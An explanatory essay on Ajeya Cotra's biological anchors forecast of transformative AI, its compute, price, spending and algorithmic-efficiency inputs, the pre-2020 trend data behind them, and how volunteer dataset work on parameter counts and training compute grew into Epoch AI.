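# AI Trend Datasets and the Biological Anchors Forecast: Measuring Compute, Prices, Algorithmic Efficiency and Data

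## What the biological anchors forecast computes and which inputs it left rough

The biological anchors model forecasts when it will become affordable to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on society would be as large as that of the industrial revolution. It gets its name from estimating the computation TAI needs by comparison with brains, lifetimes, genomes and evolution. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. In September 2020 she shared the report and its accompanying computer model on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), and asked for comments. She warned readers that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view.

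The draft is more than 200 pages long and probably few people read all of it, but its results spread widely. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra asked in which year a single project could afford the computation to train one transformative model, meaning one whose many running copies would together have the required impact. This is narrower than asking when TAI will arrive, but *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide to the report, explains why it is still informative. Training one very large model resembles what developers already do. It is also an unusually brute-force route, so the date at which it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on the date of TAI. Cotra expected her forecast to overstate the chance of TAI in the near years, when bottlenecks such as regulation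 might intervene, and to understate it in later years, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

### The affordability condition

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. In the model, TAI is affordable in year Y if

R ≤ S(Y) × P(Y) × A(Y)

Here R is the number of FLOP the final training run would take with 2020 algorithms. S(Y) is willingness to spend, the most a developer would pay for the compute for a single training run in year Y. P(Y) is price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar buys in year Y. A(Y) is the algorithmic gain, the factor by which better methods cut the necessary compute between 2020 and year Y, so A(2020) = 1.

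Spending times price-performance gives the physical compute of the run. Multiplying that by the algorithmic gain gives effective compute, the amount of computation that would have achieved as much with the methods of the base year. If algorithms come to need only a tenth of the computation they needed in 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, describes the adjustment as how much better a FLOP in year Y is than a FLOP in 2020. Cotra's spreadsheet instead reduces the compute requirement over time, which gives an equivalent inequality.

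R, the training-requirements distribution, is an extremely wide probability distribution. Barnett notes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that it gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The three quantities on the right-hand side are single curves, so each has one value in any given year. The probability that TAI is affordable by that year is the share of the distribution that lies at or below the product of those values.

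Compute was the natural thing to count because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's performance improves predictably as developers train it with more computation. Epoch AI adds that many of the methods behind deep learning's successes were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to run them. It also notes that compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

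### Halving times and yearly multiples

Forecasters state a trend either as a doubling (or halving) time or as a yearly multiple, and the two are easy to confuse. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. If a cost halves every T years, the same amount of money buys 2^(1/T) times as much as it did the year before.

| Doubling or halving time | Calculation | Yearly multiple | Growth over ten years |
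|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2^(1/2.5) | 1.32× | 16× |
| 16 months | 2^(12/16) | 1.68× | about 180× |
| 8 months | 2^(12/8) | 2.8× | about 33,000× |

These rates need care because differences between them compound, as the last column shows. Shortening the doubling time from 16 months to 8 multiplies growth over a decade by about 180. For a yearly multiple m, the doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of m, so growth of 3× a year is a doubling time of about 7.6 months.

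Effective compute is the product of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so their yearly growth factors multiply. Suppose spending doubles every two years (1.41× a year), price-performance every 2.5 years (1.32×) and algorithmic efficiency every three years (1.26×). Effective compute then grows about 2.35× a year and doubles in just under ten months.

### The values Cotra chose in 2020

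| Input | Starting value | Rate of change | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, hence 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | doubles every 2.5 years (1.32× a year) | about six orders of magnitude of improvement |
| Willingness to spend | $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 | doubles about every 2 years (1.41× a year) | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows at 3% a year |
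| Algorithmic gain | 1 in 2020 | requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor (1.41× to 1.22× a year) | one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |
| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | a distribution from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP | fixed | none |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Because of the ceilings, each of the three trends in the model is a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then flattens.

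For the price figure, Cotra started from the rental price of an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip, at roughly a dollar an hour, and assumed that a training run achieves about a third of a chip's peak speed. She chose a rate of improvement midway between two records. Price-performance had doubled every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018, but every one to two years under Moore's law, the older and longer trend. She thought the recent slowdown was more informative, but not informative enough to extrapolate over a period several times its length. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on the V100. Barnett found these reasons weak and thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic.

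Cotra argued for her spending estimates at greater length. The most expensive training run in a published paper at the time was that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, at roughly $1 million. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 meant ten doublings, or one about every six months. She based her 2040 estimate on the finances of the largest technology companies, which held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, had market values around ten times that, and could perhaps borrow between 10% and 50% of their market value for one project. A project costing hundreds of billions of dollars therefore seemed possible. Since the whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final run, she estimated $100 billion for that run. She based the ceiling of 1% of GDP on past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over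 five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years.

The doubling time is less settled than it appears in the table. Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to "about two years", while Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists 2.5 years as the model's value.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one measurement, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months. She chose a longer halving time by judgement, arguing that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do so for a transformative task. She thought efficiency on such a task would have to improve through proxies, and perhaps on several problems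 at once. She published no formula for the change and expected many readers to want a different adjustment. The halving time also varies by anchor, because an anchor with a low compute requirement leaves less room for further savings.

In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given result has halved every three years since 2020, the algorithmic gain is about 3.2, which makes 1.3 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Leaving the ceilings aside, between 2025 and 2040 spending grows 100-fold, price-performance 64-fold and algorithmic efficiency 32-fold, so effective compute rises about 200,000-fold, to 2.6 × 10³² FLOP. A transformative model that needs 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is then affordable, and one that needs 10³³ becomes affordable a few years later.

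No single trend dominates in that example, so an error in any one of their rates matters. If Cotra had kept the 16-month halving time, the algorithmic gain between 2025 and 2040 would have been about 2,400-fold instead of 32-fold.

### The output

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that the compute for TAI is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 (Epoch AI gives 47%) and 78% by 2100. The probability passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. It does not reach 90% this century, partly because Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all her anchors being much too low. She rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

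The forecast changes substantially when other people's estimates replace Cotra's trend inputs. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, answered questions close to three of those inputs. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left the training-requirements distribution unchanged. The superforecasters expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. They expected faster progress than Cotra only in algorithmic efficiency, with a halving time of 1.6 years. The probability for 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to around 2090. Slower spending growth accounted for more of the shift than any other input.

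The comparison is loose. The forecasters were answering somewhat different questions (for instance, about retail chip prices, whereas Cotra had in mind what large companies pay), and their own stated probability of TAI was far lower than the model's output even with their inputs. The comparison is still a useful test of the model's sensitivity, since changing only the trends moved the median by about four decades.

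The 2020 output shows none of that sensitivity. Barnett objects that Cotra entered each trend as a point estimate, so the final distribution's spread over the years reflects only uncertainty about R, not uncertainty about the trends. I think this objection is correct about the headline curve, though Cotra did run a separate sensitivity analysis with more aggressive and more conservative settings.

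However, wider ranges for the trend inputs would add probability to early dates as well as late ones, so the objection supports flattening the curve but doesn't by itself justify shifting it later.

### How much work the trend inputs had received

Cotra wrote in the announcement that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that many input parameters "aren't pinned down well". Most of her remaining work went into the training-requirements distribution. In the report, she calls the trend forecasts "much more tentative and unstable than my hypothesis distributions" and encourages readers to enter their own forecasts in a template spreadsheet.

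She was blunter about individual inputs. The section on algorithms begins, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time thinking about this one. On hardware, she wrote that she had not read the semiconductor industry's detailed technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and that a conversation with one could easily change her mind. In August 2022, she described all three trends as simple extrapolations that she had not thought about much.

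By then she had already found a large error in her 2020 starting value for computation per dollar. The A100 was replacing the V100 that year and delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and training runs were reaching about half of peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections raise the starting value nearly tenfold. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, a tenfold increase takes a little over eight years.

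Cotra called the hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken". Other numbers in the report were more uncertain, but a few weeks with the right literature could improve the hardware numbers and could do much less for the others. She wanted other people to do that work. In the report's section of open questions, she suggested, among other things, replacing the bare extrapolations with a model of how progress in hardware and software responds to investment in research. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview for the podcast AXRP, she recommended the open questions to newcomers as a way into the field and named hardware forecasting and algorithmic progress as examples. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who criticised the report in its early years, praised her candour but complained, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that she had "spent time on the wrong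 things", which is consistent with her own comment on the hardware numbers.

Chip prices, the cost of training runs and the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance all leave records, so researchers can measure these three trends and compare them with Cotra's curves. They cannot check the training-requirements distribution as a whole, because nobody can observe what a transformative model takes to train until somebody has trained one. The distribution also depends on an assumption about how much data a model of a given size needs. Nobody can observe the data requirement of TAI either, but researchers can compare the assumed amount with the existing stock of text and other material.

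## Measurements of AI inputs that existed before 2020

Cotra had little existing data for her three trends. A few series tracked the price of computing hardware, one analysis of 15 systems tracked the size of training runs, and she knew of only two papers that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically. None of this work was designed to measure exactly the quantities in her formula, and much of it used small or selective samples.

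### The price of computation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had collected evidence on hardware prices since 2015. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run records. Two of them, one by the economist William Nordhaus and one by Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber, took much of their data from the roboticist Hans Moravec, though Muehlhauser and Rieber did so indirectly. The third, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, used a separate list of processor prices. The fourth was a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts found dubious, partly because its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any AI Impacts could find.

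The four records are therefore not independent, but they agree fairly well on the recent growth rate. From about 1990, computation per dollar grew tenfold roughly every four years. Over the whole period since the 1940s, the rate depends on the unit. Instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold about every five years, and FLOP/s per dollar about every 7.7 years. The FLOP/s figure comes from Sandberg and Bostrom alone, because the Wikipedia table has only two entries from before 1990.

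AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing*, an assessment from late 2017, gives a much slower rate for graphics processors (GPUs), which were then the cheapest source of computation. The researchers took peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia, AMD and Xeon Phi chips, leaving out the many chips with no listed price, and found that peak speed per dollar improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Old copies of a list of best-value GPUs, kept by the benchmarking site Passmark, gave a figure of 12 years. The researchers warned that they had repeatedly got unbelievable results and then searched for the error responsible, so any remaining errors probably made the results look believable.

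AI Impacts published a larger study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, in March 2020, six months before Cotra shared her draft. Asya Bergal and her colleagues gathered 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs. The rate of change they found in price per FLOPS depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. Single-precision arithmetic uses 32-bit numbers, while half-precision arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for deep learning. A fused multiply-add does a multiplication and an addition in one step, and Nvidia had recently begun building dedicated circuits for it.

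| Record | Period | Time for a tenfold improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar, long run | since the 1940s | 7.7 years | 2.3 years |
| All computing, recent decades | about 1990 to 2015 | 4 years | 1.2 years |
| GPUs, single precision, launch prices | to 2017 | 10–16 years | 3.0–4.8 years |
| GPUs, single precision, market prices | 2011 to 2020 | 17 years | 5.1 years |
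| GPUs, half precision, market prices | 2015 to 2020 | 10 years | 3.0 years |
| GPUs, half-precision fused multiply-add | 2015 to 2020 | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| Cotra's assumption | from 2020 | 8.3 years | 2.5 years |

Cotra weighed a recent doubling time of three to four years for computation per dollar against Moore's law. That range agrees with AI Impacts' 2017 assessment and with an estimate of 3.5 years by another research group, Median Group, which Barnett cites in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. She chose 2.5 years, and the last three GPU rows of the table include both shorter and longer doubling times. Over a decade, computation per dollar would grow by a factor of about 4 at the slowest of these three rates and 100 at the fastest.

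The fused multiply-add row is the closest to what a training run does, but it is the hardest to extrapolate. It covers only five years, and AI Impacts suspected that some of the gain came from chip designers giving more of each chip to half-precision arithmetic, which they can do only until the chip is full. A commenter on Barnett's post similarly suggested that specialised chips, better networking and lower precision could make the price of AI computation fall faster than that of computation in general, though perhaps only for about ten years.

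The prices are also a poor match for the forecast, which needs the cost to a large developer of each operation a training run actually performs. AI Impacts recorded retail prices for theoretical peak speed, nearly all of them from Passmark, and did not know what companies paid in bulk. If bulk discounts and the gap between peak and actual speed stay constant, they affect the starting level but not the rate of improvement. AI Impacts' GPU series could not have supplied Cotra's starting level, because she started from a cloud rental price and the series cover only purchases.

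### A 300,000-fold rise in training compute

The best-known measurement of the period was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of 15 systems released from 2012 onwards. The first was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and among the last was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between those two. The best-fitting trend across all 15 systems was a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a 300,000-fold rise (about 18 doublings) takes a little over five years.

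Secondary accounts give slightly different numbers because OpenAI changed its text. AI Impacts' *trend in compute used in training for headline ai results* preserves an earlier wording, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months and notes that Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling period, would have produced a 12-fold rise. OpenAI's later version gives a doubling time of 3.4 months and uses a two-year period for Moore's law, which would have produced a 7-fold rise.

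Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute in two ways. When a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the run achieved about a third of that peak. Both methods work for AlexNet, which was trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At 33% utilisation, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and counting operations gives almost the same answer.

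Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true values, a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise. Some estimates are less certain than that. For Google's neural translation system, they had only a research model's training time, so they multiplied by about 32 to account for the production version's larger dataset.

The choice of systems is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Amodei and Hernandez included results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had published enough detail for an estimate. The line therefore describes the growth of record-setting runs, and with only 15 points, its slope depends heavily on the few at each end. The two largest, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, are closely related game-playing programs from one company. In an appendix, OpenAI lists important results that used little compute, none of which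 affected the fitted line. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was introduced in a 2017 paper using about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI later studied more systems over a longer period and found that the 3.4-month doubling time was too short.

Selecting the largest runs suits Cotra's purpose in one respect, because she asks what the best-funded project could afford. However, the analysis does not separate spending from price-performance. OpenAI attributed most of the growth in compute to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and a smaller part to better chips, but gave no figures for the split.

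An addendum extended the record back to 1959 with about ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. Before 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. The estimates are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. AI's historical booms and busts are barely visible in the data, but the chart has no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, a text-to-speech network of the 1980s, so it could not show much about the years between. The record is mainly useful to a forecaster for showing that about five years of very fast growth followed five decades of slow growth. It does not show which trend to extrapolate.

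Cotra assumed slower growth than the 3.4-month doubling trend. She assumed that spending would rise a thousandfold and price-performance fourfold from 2020 to 2025, which implies that the physical compute of the largest training run doubles about every five months. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply a doubling about every 13 months.

### How long developers could pay for the growth

Two guest posts on AI Impacts' site examined what OpenAI's trend implied. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked when it would become unaffordable. He took a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is a tenfold increase about every year, and set against it AI Impacts' two rates for the price of computation, tenfold every 4 or every 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He made a small slip in the conversion. The correct figures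 are about 1.05 and 1.3 years, which shortens his results by less than a tenth.)

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preparatory runs. He then considered two limits:

- A private company might spend up to $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, comparable to the peak of the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that in five to six years.

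A thousandfold improvement from new hardware would extend the trend by only three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years from 2018 unless the economy changed drastically.

Errors in the hardware data barely affect this conclusion, because compute was growing so much faster than prices were falling that a threefold difference in the price trend moves the government's limit by only about a year. A tenfold error in the starting cost shifts the end date by little more than a year. But the conclusion gives only an upper bound. As Carey pointed out, developers could stop much earlier if larger experiments were not worth the money.

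His division of the trend into price and spending is less certain. Heim argues in *Transformative AI and Compute* that it was unclear how much of the growth came from spending, because the move from general-purpose processors to GPUs had raised performance faster than Moore's law would suggest. The starting costs were also uncertain, because neither Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero nor Cotra's for AlphaStar comes from a record of what DeepMind paid. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost around $3 million by assuming that Google's internal costs were a tenth of its public cloud price.

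Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. Observers already knew how much AI had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each increase in compute had produced less improvement than they thought. Faster growth would also reach financial limits sooner. Someone who believed that compute drove progress should therefore expect a slowdown fairly soon, and expect AI's abilities at that point to be underwhelming.

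The first half of this argument is a weak objection to the biological anchors model, because the model does not extrapolate the returns to past spending. The second half applies directly, and Cotra's ceiling on spending reflects it. In a footnote, Garfinkel says an optimist would need to show how much compute a system as capable as the brain requires, that this much will be available before growth stops, and that having it would be nearly enough. He thought it would be very difficult to make a compelling case for all three. Cotra's report in effect attempts the first two at length.

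### Algorithmic progress in six domains

Evidence was scarcest on algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, dates from 2020. The only earlier systematic attempt she knew of was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Grace called the survey "a collection of first glances" and used whatever records were easy to find. Her aim was to learn how quickly an AI might improve once improving its own intelligence was an algorithmic problem.

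| Domain | What Grace measured | Rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | solver performance in competitions | 5–15% improvement a year |
| Chess and Go | playing strength | about 50 Elo rating points a year in chess and one stone a year in Go, about half of it from hardware |
| Factoring | size of the largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year, hardware's share unclear |
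| Physics simulation | effective speed | about half the gain from hardware |
| Operations research | speed of mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation | roughly doubles each year on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | accuracy at tasks such as translation and vision | steeply diminishing gains in most tasks |

Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She also warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that have improved fastest, and she trusted competitions more than examples chosen afterwards. In her satisfiability data, a chosen example improved much faster than the competition problems did. Solving times fell by about 19% a year on the 189 competition problems that were written by hand or taken from industry and could be compared over two years. One problem that a specialist had picked to illustrate the field's progress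 took over 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001.

Cotra gives two reasons in her report for not examining the survey in detail. Grace wrote it largely before the deep learning boom and mostly about other kinds of algorithm, and its results are hard to convert into the number Cotra needed, the fall in the computation required for a fixed task. Both reasons are sound. The machine learning section, which is closest to Cotra's subject, reports accuracy, and a rise in parsing accuracy from 90% to 93% could come from better methods, more data or faster computers. Grace suggested the better approach of running historical algorithms on modern hardware, and Hernandez and Brown later did something close to this.

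Cotra relied instead on a summary by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had given Grace ideas and feedback. He thought her results were consistent with the required computation halving every 13 to 36 months. The 13-month figure is close to Grace's figure for mixed integer programming. The 36-month figure is harder to reconcile with the satisfiability competitions, where Grace's overall figure of about 10% less time a year implies a halving time of more than six years. Halving every 36 months fits her general conclusion better, because that is the rate if hardware doubles every 18 months and algorithms contribute half as much.

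Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years run from the middle of Christiano's range to slightly beyond its slow end, so they are cautious compared with his summary. But that summary is one person's reading of a survey that includes no measurements of the compute needed to train a neural network.

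## How Epoch AI began as spreadsheets of parameter counts and training compute

Epoch AI, which made most of the later measurements of these trends, began in 2021 as a few volunteers with a spreadsheet. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Sevilla and Villalobos (2021) asked LessWrong readers to help record the size of notable machine learning systems. Jaime Sevilla was then working on a doctorate in AI, and Pablo Villalobos had a background in mathematics and computer science. They had over 100 entries and wanted one system for each year from 2000 to 2020 in every main field, such as language, vision and games. They asked volunteers for about an hour a week, and volunteers only needed to be able to work out a neural network's parameter count from its design.

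A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Sevilla and Villalobos called parameter count "hardly the most important metric" and hoped to understand compute and dataset size better too. They began with parameters because the counts were easy to get. Most papers either stated the count or described the architecture fully enough to calculate it. Few papers stated their training compute, and estimating it usually requires further details about the chips or the training process.

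### The dataset of June 2021

Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published their data in June 2021 with a short analysis, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which is now on Epoch AI's website. The dataset had 139 systems from 1952 to 2021 and was, as far as they knew, the largest public one of its kind. They chose systems by a loose standard of notability based on citations, awards and historical importance. If a paper presented a model in several sizes, they usually recorded the main version or the largest.

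Model size showed no jump in 2011–2012, around the time of AlexNet. Language models began growing faster at some point between 2016 and 2018, when the doubling time for their size fell from about 18 months to between four and eight months. These figures are rough, and another estimate in the same post, made by eye, gives a later doubling time of three to five months. The post suggested that researchers might have noticed the advantages of larger models, or that new architectures such as the transformer might have made size more worthwhile, but it did not settle on a cause.

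Sevilla and his co-authors found a smooth trend in parameter counts through 2012. They tentatively inferred that deep learning took off because steadily improving methods had overtaken their rivals, rather than because of any single algorithmic advance. Parameter counts are weak evidence for this. AlexNet's developers trained it on GPUs, which increased the computation available to train a network without necessarily changing its size. The volunteers later collected compute figures and found much faster growth after 2012 than before.

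The post describes several biases in how the volunteers chose systems. They favoured academic papers over commercial systems, recent work over old, and papers in English. They concentrated on language, vision and games, with few entries for speech recognition or self-driving cars, and leaned towards systems they found interesting. They also favoured papers that made parameter counts easy to find, especially papers about models built to test how large a model could be. This preference could exaggerate recent growth if such experiments were rarer in earlier decades. The volunteers expected to have made mistakes and offered $5 for each correction or new system, up to a total of $600.

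Parameter counts are also hard to compare across designs. A commenter on the original call for help pointed out that mixture-of-experts models run each input through only a small part of the network. Such a model might have over a trillion parameters and use perhaps 20 billion of them on any one input, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses nearly all of its 175 billion. Parameter counts are even harder to compare across fields. AlphaZero has fewer parameters than AlexNet but took almost 100,000 times as much computation to train. The commenter advised plotting systems by FLOP instead.

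### The parameter gap

The dataset kept growing after the volunteers turned to training compute, and by 2022 it had 238 models. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) fitted trend lines to it and found that model sizes began growing faster around mid-2018.

| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
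| All | 1952–2018 | 109 | 39 months | 1.2× |
| All | 2018–2022 | 129 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |
| Below 20 billion parameters | 2018–2022 | 102 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Above 70 billion parameters | 2018–2022 | 27 | no trend | – |

The last two rows reflect a gap in model sizes that Derek Jones, another analyst of the data, had noticed first. Researchers had published many models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a fair number with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. Splitting the models at this gap greatly changes the estimated growth rate, and Villalobos and his colleagues warned that dividing such a small sample risks overfitting.

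To test whether chance could explain the gap, they assumed that the logarithm of model size rises in a straight line over time, with normally distributed noise:

log(s) = βt + ε

Here s is the model's size, t is the year, β is the slope and ε is the noise. They fitted this equation to the data, simulated 238 models on the real publication dates, and recorded the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. After 10,000 simulations, they estimated that the probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000.

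That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Ten thousand simulations are too few to measure such a small probability directly, and the test assumes a single steady trend, although the same paper finds a sharp acceleration. Nearly all the models above the gap are language models, and when the researchers repeated the test on language models alone, the probability was 2%. Their selection rules also kept some models out of the range. They recorded only the largest model in each paper, which excluded a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic did not meet their criteria for notability.

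Jones had suggested that specially configured supercomputers become more economical than ordinary cloud hardware at about 50 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues rejected this, because developers had trained most models on both sides of the gap with chips that anyone could rent. They could not rule out a different engineering threshold. A single computing node, with 8 or 16 GPUs, can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Developers have to split a larger model between nodes, which takes considerable engineering work. This work doesn't grow much with model size, so a developer who has done it has a reason to go well beyond 20 billion. However, the practitioners they wrote to had not mentioned this as a major factor.

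They thought competition best explained the gap. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, and a developer who wanted to beat it had to build a larger model or find a new method. Yet Word2vec, an earlier language system, had made a similar jump in size without leaving a gap. If either explanation is right, model size can jump or stall for reasons that have little to do with how much computation a developer can afford, and is therefore a poor substitute for the quantity in Cotra's formula.

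### From parameters to training compute

In a follow-up post of 1 July 2021, Sevilla asked for more volunteers to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and record their findings in a spreadsheet. He recommended the work as a first project for people interested in scaling laws. Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer on a summer fellowship with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, worked with the group to add estimates of training compute. He published the first results that September in his four-part series, *Transformative AI and Compute*.

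The compute data covered 57 systems from 1957 to 2021. Training compute doubled every 18 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months afterwards, much slower than the 3.4-month doubling time in OpenAI's analysis. Only three of the newer systems (AlphaStar, GPT-3 and Google's chatbot Meena) used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's analysis.

For the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, Heim's data gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. This agrees well with OpenAI's figure, but the two results are hardly independent, because OpenAI's 15 systems are among the 17 or so that Heim had for those years. The other 28 of his 45 systems from 2012 onwards came out after AlphaZero, so the slower overall rate comes from them. Volunteers had chosen these newer systems for their importance, citations or benchmark records. A commenter on Heim's post pointed out that OpenAI's preference for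 compute-heavy systems would by itself tend to produce a faster doubling time. Heim thought the difference probably came from both the selection and a real slowdown, but he could not say how much each contributed. He advised caution because the dataset was incomplete and most of its numbers were estimates.

The second part of the series follows the structure of Cotra's model. Heim discussed compute prices and then spending, but treated algorithmic progress as out of scope. He also listed the ways she thought hardware could improve over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chip designs suited to deep learning a factor of 6. Three kinds of saving, from longer product cycles and from economies of scale, would contribute a factor of 2 each. Multiplied together, these gains come to 144, somewhat short of the factor of 256 that Cotra's doubling time of 2.5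 years implies over the same period.

Heim cited Cotra's call for better hardware forecasts and a similar remark by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky said better compute projections could change his mind a lot, although he expected them to come out much the same.

Heim wrote in his summary of the series that the obstacle was a shortage of data, because developers rarely published the compute or cost of a training run. He asked researchers to report the number of operations, the number format, the chips, their utilisation and the approximate cost. He suggested software that would display compute use as readily as a model's error, and thought the leading conferences could require disclosure for publication.

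### The founding of Epoch

In early 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a study of more than 100 systems. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the study's success led the volunteers to set up an organisation. They founded it in April 2022 and first called it Epoch. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced it publicly on 27 June and named seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Heim, Tamay Besiroglu, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho.

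Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, funded Epoch with a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022 (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*, 2022). Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, acted as fiscal sponsor and supported Epoch's operations. By the time of the *Epoch Impact Report 2022*, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time staff. Its advisers were Neil Thompson of MIT and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who had written his own forecast, based on how long other ambitious research projects have taken.

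The founders planned two lines of research. In one, they would collect data on trends in machine learning, explain the trends and extrapolate them. In the other, they would use economics and statistics to model when and how fast advanced AI would arrive. The measured trends would supply parameters for the models, and the models would show which trends most needed measuring. For example, of the superforecasters' inputs, spending growth shifted Cotra's forecast most, so a researcher who wanted to narrow the forecast had a reason to measure spending early.

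### How far the anchor model prompted this work

By the summer of 2022, Epoch had clear links to Cotra's report. Heim, now a founder, had organized his analysis around her formula. The announcement listed Ho's illustrated guide to the biological anchors report and his guide to Davidson's forecast among Epoch's main publications so far. Epoch AI's own version of the announcement includes a diagram of Cotra's model. Epoch's stated mission was to clarify when and how TAI would be developed, and it defined TAI much as Cotra had. Her name later appeared next to Davidson's on Epoch AI's team page.

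The first documents give a different motive. The June 2021 post describes its aim as helping to separate AI progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger models. It mentions neither TAI nor biological anchors. It cites OpenAI's studies of compute and of algorithmic efficiency, but not Cotra's report, which had been public for nine months.

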